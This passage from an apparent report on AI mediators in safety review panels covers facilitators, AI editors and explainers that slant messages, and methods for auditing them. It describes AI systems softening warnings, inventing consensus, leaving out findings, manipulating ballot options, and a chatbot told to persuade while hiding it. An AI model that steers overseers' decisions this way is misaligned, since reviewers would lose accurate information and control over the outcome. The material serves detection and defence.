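The gap matters because developers now use participants' feelings to improve facilitators. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, built a system that writes its own facilitation rules from transcripts, participants' feedback and an AI judge's preferences. In 462 new conversations, people reported more comfort and less friction than in earlier conversations with hand-written rules, and the facilitator took 24.7% fewer turns. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings, which Liu and colleagues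 interpret as a sign of fairness. But members who feel equally well treated may still have unequal influence. In one task, groups had to choose a charity, and agreement on any charity counted as success, so a facilitator trained this way could learn to steer the choice without anyone noticing.

### When each member knows something different

The charity groups had little need to pool information because everyone read the same descriptions. A facilitator might help more when members hold different facts, as the nine reviewers do. Two experiments with hidden profiles tested this and reached different results.

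Alsobay and colleagues had groups choose a host city and found that AI facilitation increased participation. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without one and 47% of groups with an untrained human facilitator. One likely reason is that 68% of the AI's messages addressed a member directly, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. But members did not feel they had contributed more, which is the reverse of the pattern in the charity study.

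The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with an AI facilitator, 23% chose the best city, which was not significantly different from the 31% of groups without one. If the AI-facilitated groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Members had heard the evidence but stayed with the city they had preferred at the start.

Córdova and colleagues had more success with groups of three choosing a job candidate. After each new message, a language model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarise, prompt a quiet member, or argue against an emerging agreement. The facilitator made the highest-scoring intervention if its score exceeded 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it did not have the right answer. The share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether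 the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

Part of this gain may come from greater unanimity rather than better judgement. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, and a group counted as a failure if only two of its three members chose correctly. But when the facilitator addressed the whole group, members also shared more of their private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

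The two experiments differed in many ways, including the model and the timing of its messages. The most important difference for overseers may be whether members' initial facts favoured the same option. In the candidate experiment, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so nobody could assume that the group already agreed. In the city experiment, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. The nine reviewers all favour release at the start, so the city experiment, which had the less encouraging result, is probably the better guide to them.

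### A chatbot before the discussion

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Participants first spent seven minutes either talking with a chatbot, answering written questions alone or watching an unrelated video. Each group then spent ten minutes, with no AI present, discussing one of three policy questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.

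The chatbot asked people to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It was instructed not to argue for or against the policy, praise anyone's position or try to make people more moderate. The written questions covered the same points.

Li and colleagues measured the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which gives points for features such as justified arguments, respect for opponents' arguments and attempts to find common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had answered written questions. Both differences remained significant after a correction for the three main comparisons. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no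 difference.

The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so its scores might be biased towards the style of argument the chatbot had encouraged. Human raters scored 108 of the messages, and their totals correlated fairly well with the model's (0.70), but this sample is too small to rule out a slight bias towards the chatbot groups.

The chatbot made people change their minds earlier, but not by more overall. Before the discussion, 13.8% of chatbot users had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral about the policy, compared with 6.4% of those who watched the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount and, on average, in the same direction. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. This is better evidence than the charity study's, but it covers only three policies,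 and a private conversation can influence someone for reasons the rest of the group never hears.

The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed (d = 0.38). In groups whose members started on the same side, as the nine reviewers would, the chatbot made almost no difference, and discussion made members' views more extreme in all three conditions.

The written questions may suit review teams better than the chatbot. Among people who answered in writing, 41.7% admitted that they lacked some relevant knowledge, compared with 21.5% of chatbot users, probably because the chatbot did not ask everyone about it. These admissions did not improve the policy discussions, but a review team needs to know what nobody has checked. A company could ask each reviewer to write down what remains untested, then give all nine answers to everyone before they meet. The whole group would then see the gap in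 the monitoring tests before anyone, human or AI, began to sum up.

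## AI that edits and explains messages between people

When reviewers write down what they know, some will ask an AI to polish the text, and some of their colleagues will ask an AI to explain it. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered a button that rewrote users' posts, and X has a button that explains other people's posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the slant that language models add when they rewrite or explain text, and calculated how a small slant could affect a group whose members keep replying to one another.

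### Nine models told to keep the meaning

The researchers gave nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task, the models turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the other, they improved an existing Twitter post. The researchers instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each of five programs turned the text into a list of numbers and measured whether it was closer to the average for texts in favour or the average for texts against. The score was an average of the five results that gave more weight to the more accurate programs. Together, the programs classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments correctly.

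The slant of an edit is the post's score after the edit minus its score before. The researchers used equal numbers of posts from each side where they could, so a model that made every post more emphatic by the same amount would have an average slant of about zero. Gemma 3 12B, the model they examined most closely, had a significant slant on all six Twitter topics. It moved posts towards "in favour" on feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions.

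These averages leave out edits that put a post on the opposite side, because few users would publish one. Such reversals mostly went in the direction of the slant, as these rates for two of the models show:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: in favour became against | Gemma 3 12B: against became in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour became against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against became in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
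| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed far fewer posts on feminism than the others, so better models may edit more faithfully. It still reversed about a fifth of the posts against feminism or gun control. Some of these reversals may be scoring errors, since a scoring program that classified any polite post about women as feminist would exaggerate the shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues agree that human participants would be a useful check.

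*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers. British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know about the AI thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme views (by 4.5 points out of 100) and were more confident (by 7.8). The AI assistance exaggerated views in both directions rather than slanting them towards one side, but this too changes what a person's colleagues think they believe.

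The writers could have corrected the exaggeration, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several drafts and using reward models to pick the most faithful one reduced the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI's version less often (49% of the time, compared with 59%).

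An AI can change an argument even when asked only to fix the grammar. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". The same error in a safety report would make a warning read as a reassurance.

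### Why a model's stated opinion is a poor guide

A model's stated opinion on a topic only partly predicts the slant of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model write a statement on each topic, scored the statements with the same software, and compared the scores with the slant in the model's edits. The correlation was moderate (r = 0.41), so stated opinions accounted for only about 17% of the variation in slant. On atheism, the models wrote favourably when asked but tended to move other people's posts against it.

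The paper doesn't explain this exception, but it may arise because a model asked to improve a post makes it more upbeat. A more upbeat tone would help both Clinton and Trump, whereas a left-wing or right-wing slant would help only one of them. It would also hurt atheist posts that mock religion. Gemma turned a post saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into one about how his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today". Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues also judged AI-assisted writers 9.6 points more optimistic and slightly less angry.

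If this explanation is right, the editor may weaken overseers' warnings, because warnings are rarely upbeat. It might change "Launching before anyone has tested overnight monitoring would be reckless" to "We have an opportunity to strengthen overnight monitoring before launch." Asking the same model directly might well get the answer that a launch without tests would be reckless. A company should therefore test the editor on real warnings and not rely on its answers about safety.

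### How a small slant can grow

A slight change to one message may not matter much. But the person who reads it may then write a message that reflects the change, and the AI edits that message too. To study this, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In each round, every person forms a new view by averaging their own initial view with other people's current views, as those appear after the AI has edited them:

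xᵢ(t + 1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

- xᵢ(t) is person i's view after t rounds, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ(0) is the initial view.
- λ is stubbornness, the weight that people keep on their initial view. It can differ from person to person, but here it is the same for everyone.
- Wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. The shares add up to 1.
- f is the change that the AI makes to each view.

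In its simplest form, the AI's change is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the AI's neutral point, the view it leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original view that remains after the edit. The AI moves every other view towards ν, and moves it further when m is smaller.

Suppose that everyone starts with the same view, x₀. They all read the same thing and stay together, so the attention shares drop out. The group settles when another round no longer changes its view x:

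x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)(mx + (1 − m)ν)

Collecting the terms in x gives

x = (λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

Suppose reviewers are undecided about a release (x₀ = 0.5) and have stubbornness 0.2, and the AI has m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. A single edit moves a view from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a change of 0.03. The group settles at (0.1 + 0.064) / 0.28, about 0.586, which is 0.086 above where it started.

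| Rounds of messages | Group's view |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.554 |
| 10 | 0.583 |
| Final level | 0.586 |

The AI acts like an extra group member whose view is always 0.8. In each round, the AI's view gets only 8% of the weight in each person's new view (0.8 × 0.1), while the initial view gets 20% and colleagues' views get 72%. But colleagues' views are themselves mixtures of the initial view and the AI's, so after many rounds the result depends only on those two, weighted 20 to 8. The AI's share of the result is therefore 8/28, or 29%.

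If each reviewer votes for release when their view passes 0.55, the group changes its decision in the third round. This is steering in the strict sense, because nobody has offered a new reason.

The ratio of the final shift to a single edit is (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)), which is about 2.9 in this example. The final shift can also be smaller than a single edit. With stubbornness λ of 0.5, the ratio is 0.91, and the group ends up only 0.027 higher. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that the same ratio applies to the average view when people start with different views, provided they are equally stubborn and each has the same total influence.

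They also simulated the process on part of the real Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections, using the changes Gemma had actually made to posts instead of the simple formula. With 60% of users editing their posts this way, the long-run shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of edits. The users and their initial opinions were invented, and nobody has measured this amplification among real people. A review team may also vote after two or three rounds, before most of the shift has happened.

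### How realistic the model is

In the simple version, every message passes through the same AI. If only 60% of messages do, and everyone reads the same mix, the group in the example settles 0.058 higher instead of 0.086, which is about two thirds of the full shift.

Using several AIs would help only if their slants differed. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar slants across model families, and Röttger and colleagues never found two models with significant distortions in opposite directions. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), another simulation study, is a little more encouraging because the final responses of different models had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.4. The correlation was weakest between a European model and an American one.

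The same study found that the AI's effect depended on its instructions and the make-up of the group. An AI told to be neutral changed mixed groups least, but it pulled like-minded groups towards the middle. That pull would happen to move the nine reviewers who all favour release in the right direction by making them less sure, but none of them would learn about the overnight jobs from it.

The AI also distorts a finding less when the reviewer writes more of it first. Across the qualities that readers scored out of 100, Röttger and colleagues measured an average distortion of about 10 points when the AI worked from bullet points and 5 to 6 when it revised a complete paragraph. A company could roughly halve the distortion by asking reviewers to write full paragraphs before they use the tool.

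The opinion model also assumes that readers take edited text at face value. Respondents in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* expected discussions that used AI to be of lower quality than those run by people, but AI text seems to persuade people anyway. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed the label.

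*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of warning in conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The effect fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included orders to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

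The label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A label might do more on a colleague's edited report, since readers may not suspect that an AI has touched it. Telling readers which way the AI editor leans would probably help even more. Telling the writers seems less useful. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but those writers did not edit the text more often or like it less.

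Without a warning, readers may give edited text extra weight. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers received 20 pence and decided how much to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive triple that amount and could return some of it. They entrusted 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted authors. AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive, mainly where the AI had most distorted readers' impression of the writer. The opinion model does not capture this effect because it fixes each person's share of attention. On a review panel, someone who used the AI could gain more influence than a colleague who had better evidence but wrote it up unaided.

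The model's edits also leave the writer's own opinion unchanged. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing assistants with a built-in opinion changed both what people wrote and what they later believed. By contrast, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI rephrased messages to be more polite and to acknowledge the other person's view. The conversations improved, and participants' policy positions did not systematically shift. An instruction this narrow may be safer than a general request to improve the text.

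The least realistic assumption for expert reviewers is that opinions lie on a single line. Röttger and colleagues asked readers about 29 qualities, and AI assistance changed their answers on all of them. It roughly quadrupled the odds that a writer seemed to be a native English speaker. This may help a tester whose colleagues ignore good findings because they are written in clumsy English, but it also removes a sign that the tester may have misunderstood a question.

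Edits can also change which considerations people weigh. Abdulhai and colleagues studied the reviews that researchers wrote for a major machine-learning conference in 2026, 21% of which an AI had written or heavily edited. The AI-written reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and importance and more on whether others could reproduce and scale up the work. They also gave scores one point higher on average. Reviewers who rely on AI may differ from those who don't, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. Still, conference reviewing is much closer to model oversight than arguments on Twitter are. If overseers' judgements were recorded only on a scale from "release" to "don't release", a shift like the higher scores would be visible but the change in criteria would not.

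### The audit of "Explain this post"

An explanation can influence readers even when the original message is unchanged. X's "Explain this post" button asks Grok for background on someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They ran each post through Grok five times, following the instructions X has published for the feature. Grok made three short claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

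On pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. On pro-life posts, most supported the post and only 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated runs on the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% credible interval 9 to 38). It was also about 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one.

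This gap alone does not prove that Grok was slanted. GPT-5.4's examples of claims that take a side included plain statistics, such as the relative risks of death from abortion and childbirth. A fair explainer could also produce a gap if pro-life posts more often raised subjects on which the available facts supported them.

The next step gave stronger evidence because it kept the posts the same. X's instructions to Grok contain four guidelines for good responses, and the researchers removed one at a time. The third is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for unapologetic about one's opinions.) Including this guideline widened the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in contradiction by 5. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant, and no other guideline significantly increased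 both.

The guideline does not mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may not have had the subject in mind. A company could make the same mistake with a tool that explains testers' reports. A reasonable-sounding instruction such as "Challenge exaggerated claims about risk" could make the tool cast doubt on warnings more often than on reassurances. The company could test for this by removing the line and running the same reports again.

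The audit covers one topic, and the posts date from 2016, so it is weak evidence about Grok's explanations in general. It also tested a reconstruction of the feature using the published instructions, which may differ from those in use. In July 2025, Grok's developer blamed a run of antisemitic output partly on a line in Grok's instructions. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line never appeared in the history of the published versions.

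Explanations also go straight to the reader who asked for them, without the vote that a Community Note has to pass. The posts being explained seldom have a visible note as well. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, often to check a claim or get context, and found that only about 11% also had activity on Community Notes. Of the notes people wrote on these posts, 18.8% became visible.

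Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that slanted AI edits and explanations are legal in the European Union and probably don't count as a "systemic risk" that large platforms must reduce. If they are right, a company whose reviewers use AI to edit or explain reports would have to set its own rules. The simplest rule is to keep the original report next to the AI's version, so that a reviewer who reads about an "opportunity to strengthen monitoring" can see that a colleague called the launch reckless.

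## Where a mediator can tilt a decision, and how to detect it

Overseers can spot a slanted edit if the original report is kept next to the AI's version. But a mediator can also tilt a decision without changing anybody's words, by leaving an option off the ballot, mispredicting a vote or repeating one member's proposal more often than another's. The table compares the main systems described so far.

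| Case | What the AI or software does | Who has the last word | What outsiders can inspect | Tilt measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Groups voters and scores their statements | Anthropic | Anonymised votes and calculations | None measured |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Writes the options, finds disagreements with the Model Spec, proposes amendments | OpenAI | Participants' criteria before and after merging | None measured |
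| X's Community Writer | Picks posts, drafts notes, discards most drafts | Raters with opposing views | Code, submitted notes and ratings | None measured in its choice of posts |
| Habermas Machine | Drafts statements and predicts votes | Group members, among the finalists | Questions and participants' responses | Minorities were 29% of their groups but had 36% of the weight after critiques |
| Summaries of opinions | Condenses comments | Whoever acts on the summary | The comments, if the organiser publishes them | Unusual opinions scored about 0.3 of a point lower out of 5 |
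| Facilitators in the charity study | Lead a live chat | Group members | Sample transcripts and final payouts | One charity's share was 5.5 points lower |
| X's "Explain this post" | Explains other people's posts | The reader | Published instructions, which may differ from those in use | Support 24 points more likely for pro-life posts than pro-choice ones |

"None measured" means that nobody has reported a measurement, so there may still be a tilt. For example, researchers have studied how raters judge the notes that AI writers submit, but not whether the Community Writer's filters drop one side's corrections more often than the other's. The figure for the Habermas Machine covers winning statements, not the drafts that lost the simulated elections.

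### How a missing option changes the winner

People have the last word in every row of the table, but they can only choose among the options they see. In the Habermas Machine example, the nine reviewers ranked three statements: (A) release the model without overnight jobs, (B) release it with stronger monitoring, and (C) delay the release. A won under the Schulze rule. Now suppose that the rankings stay the same but the mediator leaves one statement out:

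| Missing statement | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| C | A beats B 6–3 | A |
| A | B beats C 7–2 | B |
| B | C beats A 5–4 | C |

Whoever writes the ballot can produce any of the three results, even though every reviewer votes honestly and the software counts correctly. Dropping B changes the decision from a limited release to a delay. This is the hardest trick to notice because B would have lost anyway, so an auditor who checked only that the rightful winner was on the ballot would find nothing wrong.

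The mediator has this much freedom because the group's preferences form a cycle. When one statement beats each of the others, the Schulze rule picks it whatever else is on the ballot, so the mediator can change the result only by leaving that statement out. It could do so by accident if, like the original Habermas Machine, it has no safeguard to keep its drafts varied.

The simplest protection is to let any reviewer add a statement to the final ballot. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes weaker protections, in a design that has not been tested. Each participant may challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if few others share their view, and the system suggests alternative wordings. Participants can also force the group to reconsider a text if enough of them object. If the threshold were 20%, for example, this would take two people in a group of nine but 200 in a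 group of a thousand, which is far too many when only one tester has noticed a danger.

### Why satisfaction, trust and agreement are poor tests

When A is left off the ballot, B wins by the widest margin in the table. An organiser who judged the process by how much the reviewers agreed would rate that ballot the best of the three, even though six of the nine reviewers prefer A to B.

Satisfaction has the same weakness. Members can compare the result with the alternatives they saw, but not with the decision they would have made without the mediator. If the mediator has changed what they want, they will sincerely approve of the outcome. In the charity study by Parisi and colleagues, people preferred having a facilitator, and consensus barely changed, even though the facilitators may have moved money away from one charity. Trust is no better a test, and it may make a tilt harder to find, because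 people who trust a mediator have less reason to check its work.

An auditor therefore needs something to compare the result with.

### Comparing groups with and without the mediator

The most direct test is to assign some groups at random to work without the mediator, then compare what the groups decide. A consistent difference shows that the mediator changed decisions, but it doesn't show whether the mediator steered members or helped them share good reasons. The test also misses shifts that cancel out across groups. For example, a mediator that always backed the first speaker would push some groups towards release and others towards delay, leaving the average unchanged.

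An extra condition can help identify the cause. In a preregistered study of 281 groups, Alsobay and colleagues gave some groups only a single written message prompting them to share information. This can separate the effect of good advice from that of an AI that keeps taking part.

Without a comparison group, even a consistent shift is hard to interpret. In both studies by Liu and colleagues, participants' opinions on contested motions moved towards the motion by an average of 0.15 on a 1-to-5 scale, although the facilitator had instructions to stay neutral. The facilitator may have caused this, or people may like a proposal more after discussing it.

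Small tilts take many groups to detect. In a paired comparison, each group makes one decision with the mediator and a similar one without it. Parisi and colleagues give the standard formula for the number of groups:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

- d is the effect size, meaning the average difference between the paired results divided by the standard deviation of those differences.
- z₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect.
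- z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d.

The numerator is about 7.85. Parisi and colleagues planned their second study for an effect of d = 0.19. For that effect, 7.85 / 0.0361 is 217.5, which rounds up to 218 groups. For an effect half that size, 7.85 / 0.009025 is 869.8, so the test needs 870 groups. If the paired differences in a charity's share had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, these two effects would be shifts of 3.8 and 1.9 points.

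Parisi and colleagues tested two facilitators, so they used a stricter threshold of 2.5%, which raises the first figure to 264 groups. They recruited 796 people, enough for 265 groups of three, but only 225 groups finished. They also planned the sample to detect changes in consensus, not shifts between charities.

A single review committee will never make 870 comparable decisions, but a company could afford to run the experiment with paid strangers. At $15 per person for an hour, 218 groups of three would cost about $9,800, and 870 groups about $39,000. But paid strangers are a poor substitute for specialists with a launch at stake, so the company would still want data from real committees.

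Small tilts matter when many committees use the same mediator. Suppose a mediator turns one decision in 50 from delay to release, which raises the share of releases from 50% to 52%. A committee that makes 20 decisions a year would have one decision changed every two and a half years, too few to notice a pattern. Across 1,000 such committees, the mediator would change 400 decisions a year. Detecting the shift would take about 9,800 decisions with the mediator and as many without it. The company that runs the mediator may be the only one with that many records, so committees that want an independent check would have to pool theirs.

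### Swapping the sides

An auditor can test for a slant by reversing the inputs, without convening any groups of overseers. If five reports favour release and four favour delay, the auditor rewrites each one to support the opposite conclusion and runs the mediator again. The summary should now favour delay as much as it favoured release before. If it leans towards release both times, the mediator has a slant.

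Real opposing arguments are seldom exact mirror images, because the facts may support one side better. To account for this, *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations* (2026) gives the model explicit evidence for or against each side. This reduced some differences in how the model treated the two sides, but others remained. The results also depended on the setup of the AI judge that scored the explanations, and people who read selected cases found distinctions that the scores did not show. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the pairs as well as score them.

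The auditor also has to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in models that assign urgency to emergency patients, ran 500 cases twice with identical inputs to measure this. If a mediator changes its recommendation in 4% of identical reruns and 5% of swapped ones, the swap probably has very little effect.

An audit's result can depend on details of the test. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four audits of models that choose between fixed options. One found that swapping pronouns changed 1% to 18% of verdicts. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, but traced this to the model's preference for whichever option came first and its habit of answering "don't know". A third found that removing the "don't know" option turned abstentions into confident stereotypes. Auditors of a mediator should shuffle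 the order of the reports and run the test both with and without "undecided" as an option.

A mediator that treats both sides fairly when it is not under pressure may still yield more easily to pressure from one side. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) applied matching pressure in opposite directions and found that a model's initial bias explained at most 17% of the pattern in its responses. To test a review panel's mediator, an auditor could add a manager's message urging it not to exaggerate the risks, then replace that message with one urging it not to understate them.

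Swapping cannot reveal a fault that harms both sides equally. A mediator that drops every finding reported by only one person would pass the test, because it would omit the gap in the overnight monitoring no matter what the reviewer who reported it had concluded.

### Adding or removing one report

An auditor can test whether the mediator used a finding that appears in only one report by removing that report and running the mediator again. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls this knockout regeneration. For example, if only one report covers overnight monitoring and the summary stays the same without it, the mediator ignored that report.

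When two reviewers report the gap, removing either report may leave the summary unchanged even though the mediator relied on both, so the auditor has to remove them together. Removing reports one at a time also can't show that the mediator missed a connection between them. The mediator might mention all three dangerous findings in separate paragraphs without connecting them, and each paragraph would disappear along with its report, as it should.

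An auditor can test whether the mediator misses connections between reports by adding a report to a copy of the case. The added report contains an invented finding that is harmless alone but alarming in combination with another finding, and the auditor checks whether the mediator's summary links the two. The auditor must keep the copy separate from the real decision.

Because outputs vary, the auditor must run each version several times. Nine reports would require 100 runs, with ten for the full set and ten for each of the nine sets with one report missing. A thousand reports would require 10,010, so an auditor might test only a random sample and the most isolated comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* estimates that removal tests would take about 15 minutes of computing for 500 participants and two hours for 5,000, and would add 50% to 60% to the cost of tracing sentences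 by similarity alone.

### Giving several models the same reports

Running the same reports through different models shows how much a summary depends on the choice of model. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, did this with 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept government food benefits. Four models sorted the comments by position and main argument. On a sample that people had labelled, each model correctly identified support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time.

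The models agreed far less on the comments' themes. All four assigned the same theme to only 1.4% of the comments, and for 78.3% they produced three or four different themes. For example, a convenience-store worker complained that stocking rules would leave perishable food to spoil. One model filed this under inventory waste, another under the burden on small stores, and two under the impact on small businesses. All of these are reasonable, but an official who saw only one would understand the objection differently depending on which one it was.

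When the researchers supplied a fixed list of 17 categories, agreement rose to 29.9%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid the disagreement without resolving it, and the models' accuracy on themes, which ranged from 41% to 70%, supports them. The list did make the results more useful for choosing which comments people should read first. The models still split three or four ways on 156 comments and disagreed about the position of another 110, so a person could start with those 266 of the 1,260.

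Anyone checking the models' labels should write their own first. In a trial with 40 comments, the human annotator changed 21 labels after seeing the models' output, and 12 of the new labels matched ideas already in that output. The models may have improved those labels, but a person who has seen the output can no longer check it independently.

Several models can also share the same tilt. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested AI editing, they found similar tilts across model families, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a summary is fair.

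### Removing parts of the instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues traced the slant in X's post explanations to one guideline by removing the guidelines one at a time. Any organisation that can see its mediator's instructions can do the same. Four guidelines require five versions of the instructions, the full set and four that each omit a different guideline.

Removing one line at a time can miss a tilt that two lines each produce independently, because the remaining line keeps it in place. Testing every combination of lines would catch this, but four lines take 16 versions and ten take 1,024. The test also works only on the instructions in use, so a company should copy them from the running system instead of relying on a published version.

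The facilitator built by Liu and colleagues makes such tests easier because it follows a readable rulebook and cites rules for each decision. An auditor can start by removing the rules it cited most often in the suspicious cases. The citations alone are weak evidence, since a model's account of why it did something may be wrong.

If a tilt came from training, changing the mediator's instructions won't reveal its source. An operator could also deliberately train a tilt into the model and publish neutral instructions.

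### Tracing a summary to its sources and back

Requiring a source for each sentence guards against invented opinions. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built such a system for 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on online consumer protection. A language model identified the topics in each response and had to support each one with an exact quotation. The researchers checked the 20,951 quotations against the originals and found that 99.1% matched exactly or nearly. The model may have made up the remaining 190 or so.

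A genuine quotation can still come from an unfair selection. Before the model read the longer documents, the software scored each paragraph and skipped those with low scores:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

The formula works well for ordinary prose but badly for tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements. This would be a serious fault in AI oversight, where the crucial evidence may be a row of test results. Bertaglia and colleagues recorded every skipped paragraph, so an auditor can at least check them for lost evidence.

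The choice of topics mattered too. The model started with seven topics but could add others, and it found concerns about age verification and about payment companies that refuse to handle certain content. A system limited to the seven topics would have missed both, even if all its quotations were accurate.

A summary can also be false when its sources are accurate. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes how models that summarised debates between AI agents reported a consensus that nobody had reached, although the positions were irreconcilable. A log of sources did not reveal this. The paper proposes checking each summary before publication and, if repairs fail, publishing a report of the disagreement. It reports a test of this method in 90 runs designed to provoke the fault.

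To find omissions, an auditor has to start with each contributor's input and check whether the summary includes it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) presents a good way to do this. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and software compared the reconstruction with the original speech. Missing content indicated omission, and added content indicated misrepresentation.

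Comparing the whole summary with the whole debate would miss serious errors. In an invented debate about spending money on doughnuts, reversing two speakers' positions in the summary lowered the overall score only from 0.79 to 0.72, still above the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase. When Cunningham and colleagues scored each speaker separately, the reversed summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56. Because this gap is small, a low score is a reason to read the summary but doesn't prove that it contains an error.

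Most of the models were less accurate in representing people who spoke in the middle of the real debates. Parties left of centre were represented more accurately than others, mainly because the summaries left out less of what they had said. Speakers of languages other than English were represented less accurately, but this also happened when the models worked from official translations, so the translators may have lost some of the meaning.

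Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries by issue, position, argument and proposal did reduce it, but the differences between parties and languages persisted. A company could summarise its testers' reports in the same way.

### Showing members their predicted votes

When a mediator predicts people's ballots, those people are best placed to correct mistakes, so Tessler and colleagues suggest showing them the predictions. In the earlier example, either of the two reviewers whose rankings the model got wrong could have spotted the error immediately.

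The organiser can also detect bias by comparing how often different groups of reviewers correct the model's predictions. Suppose reviewers who write in a second language correct 30% of the rankings the model predicts for them, and the others correct 10%. The model's predictions are then less accurate for the first group, and the organiser should stop relying on them for that group.

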